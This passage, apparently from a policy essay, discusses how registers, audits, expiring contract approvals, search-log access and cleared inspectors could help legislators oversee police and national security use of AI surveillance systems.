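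These measures also work better together. An auditor can use a register to see which systems to examine, and the audit gives councillors something specific to discuss when a contract comes up for approval. If the approval expires after two or three years, they have to consider the findings even if no newspaper has reported them. San Francisco and New Orleans had rules but still depended on journalists to discover how police were getting around them. Regular access to search logs, including requests made to other forces and alerts from private cameras, would give an auditor a chance to find such practices sooner.

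National security agencies are the hardest case because they can't publish a full list of their systems or let the public inspect their searches. Inspectors with security clearance could still check whether an agency has started using AI on data it acquired for another purpose, and publish the number of such changes without describing them. That would give legislators a reason to ask questions before the next leak, although they would have to trust the inspectors' answers.
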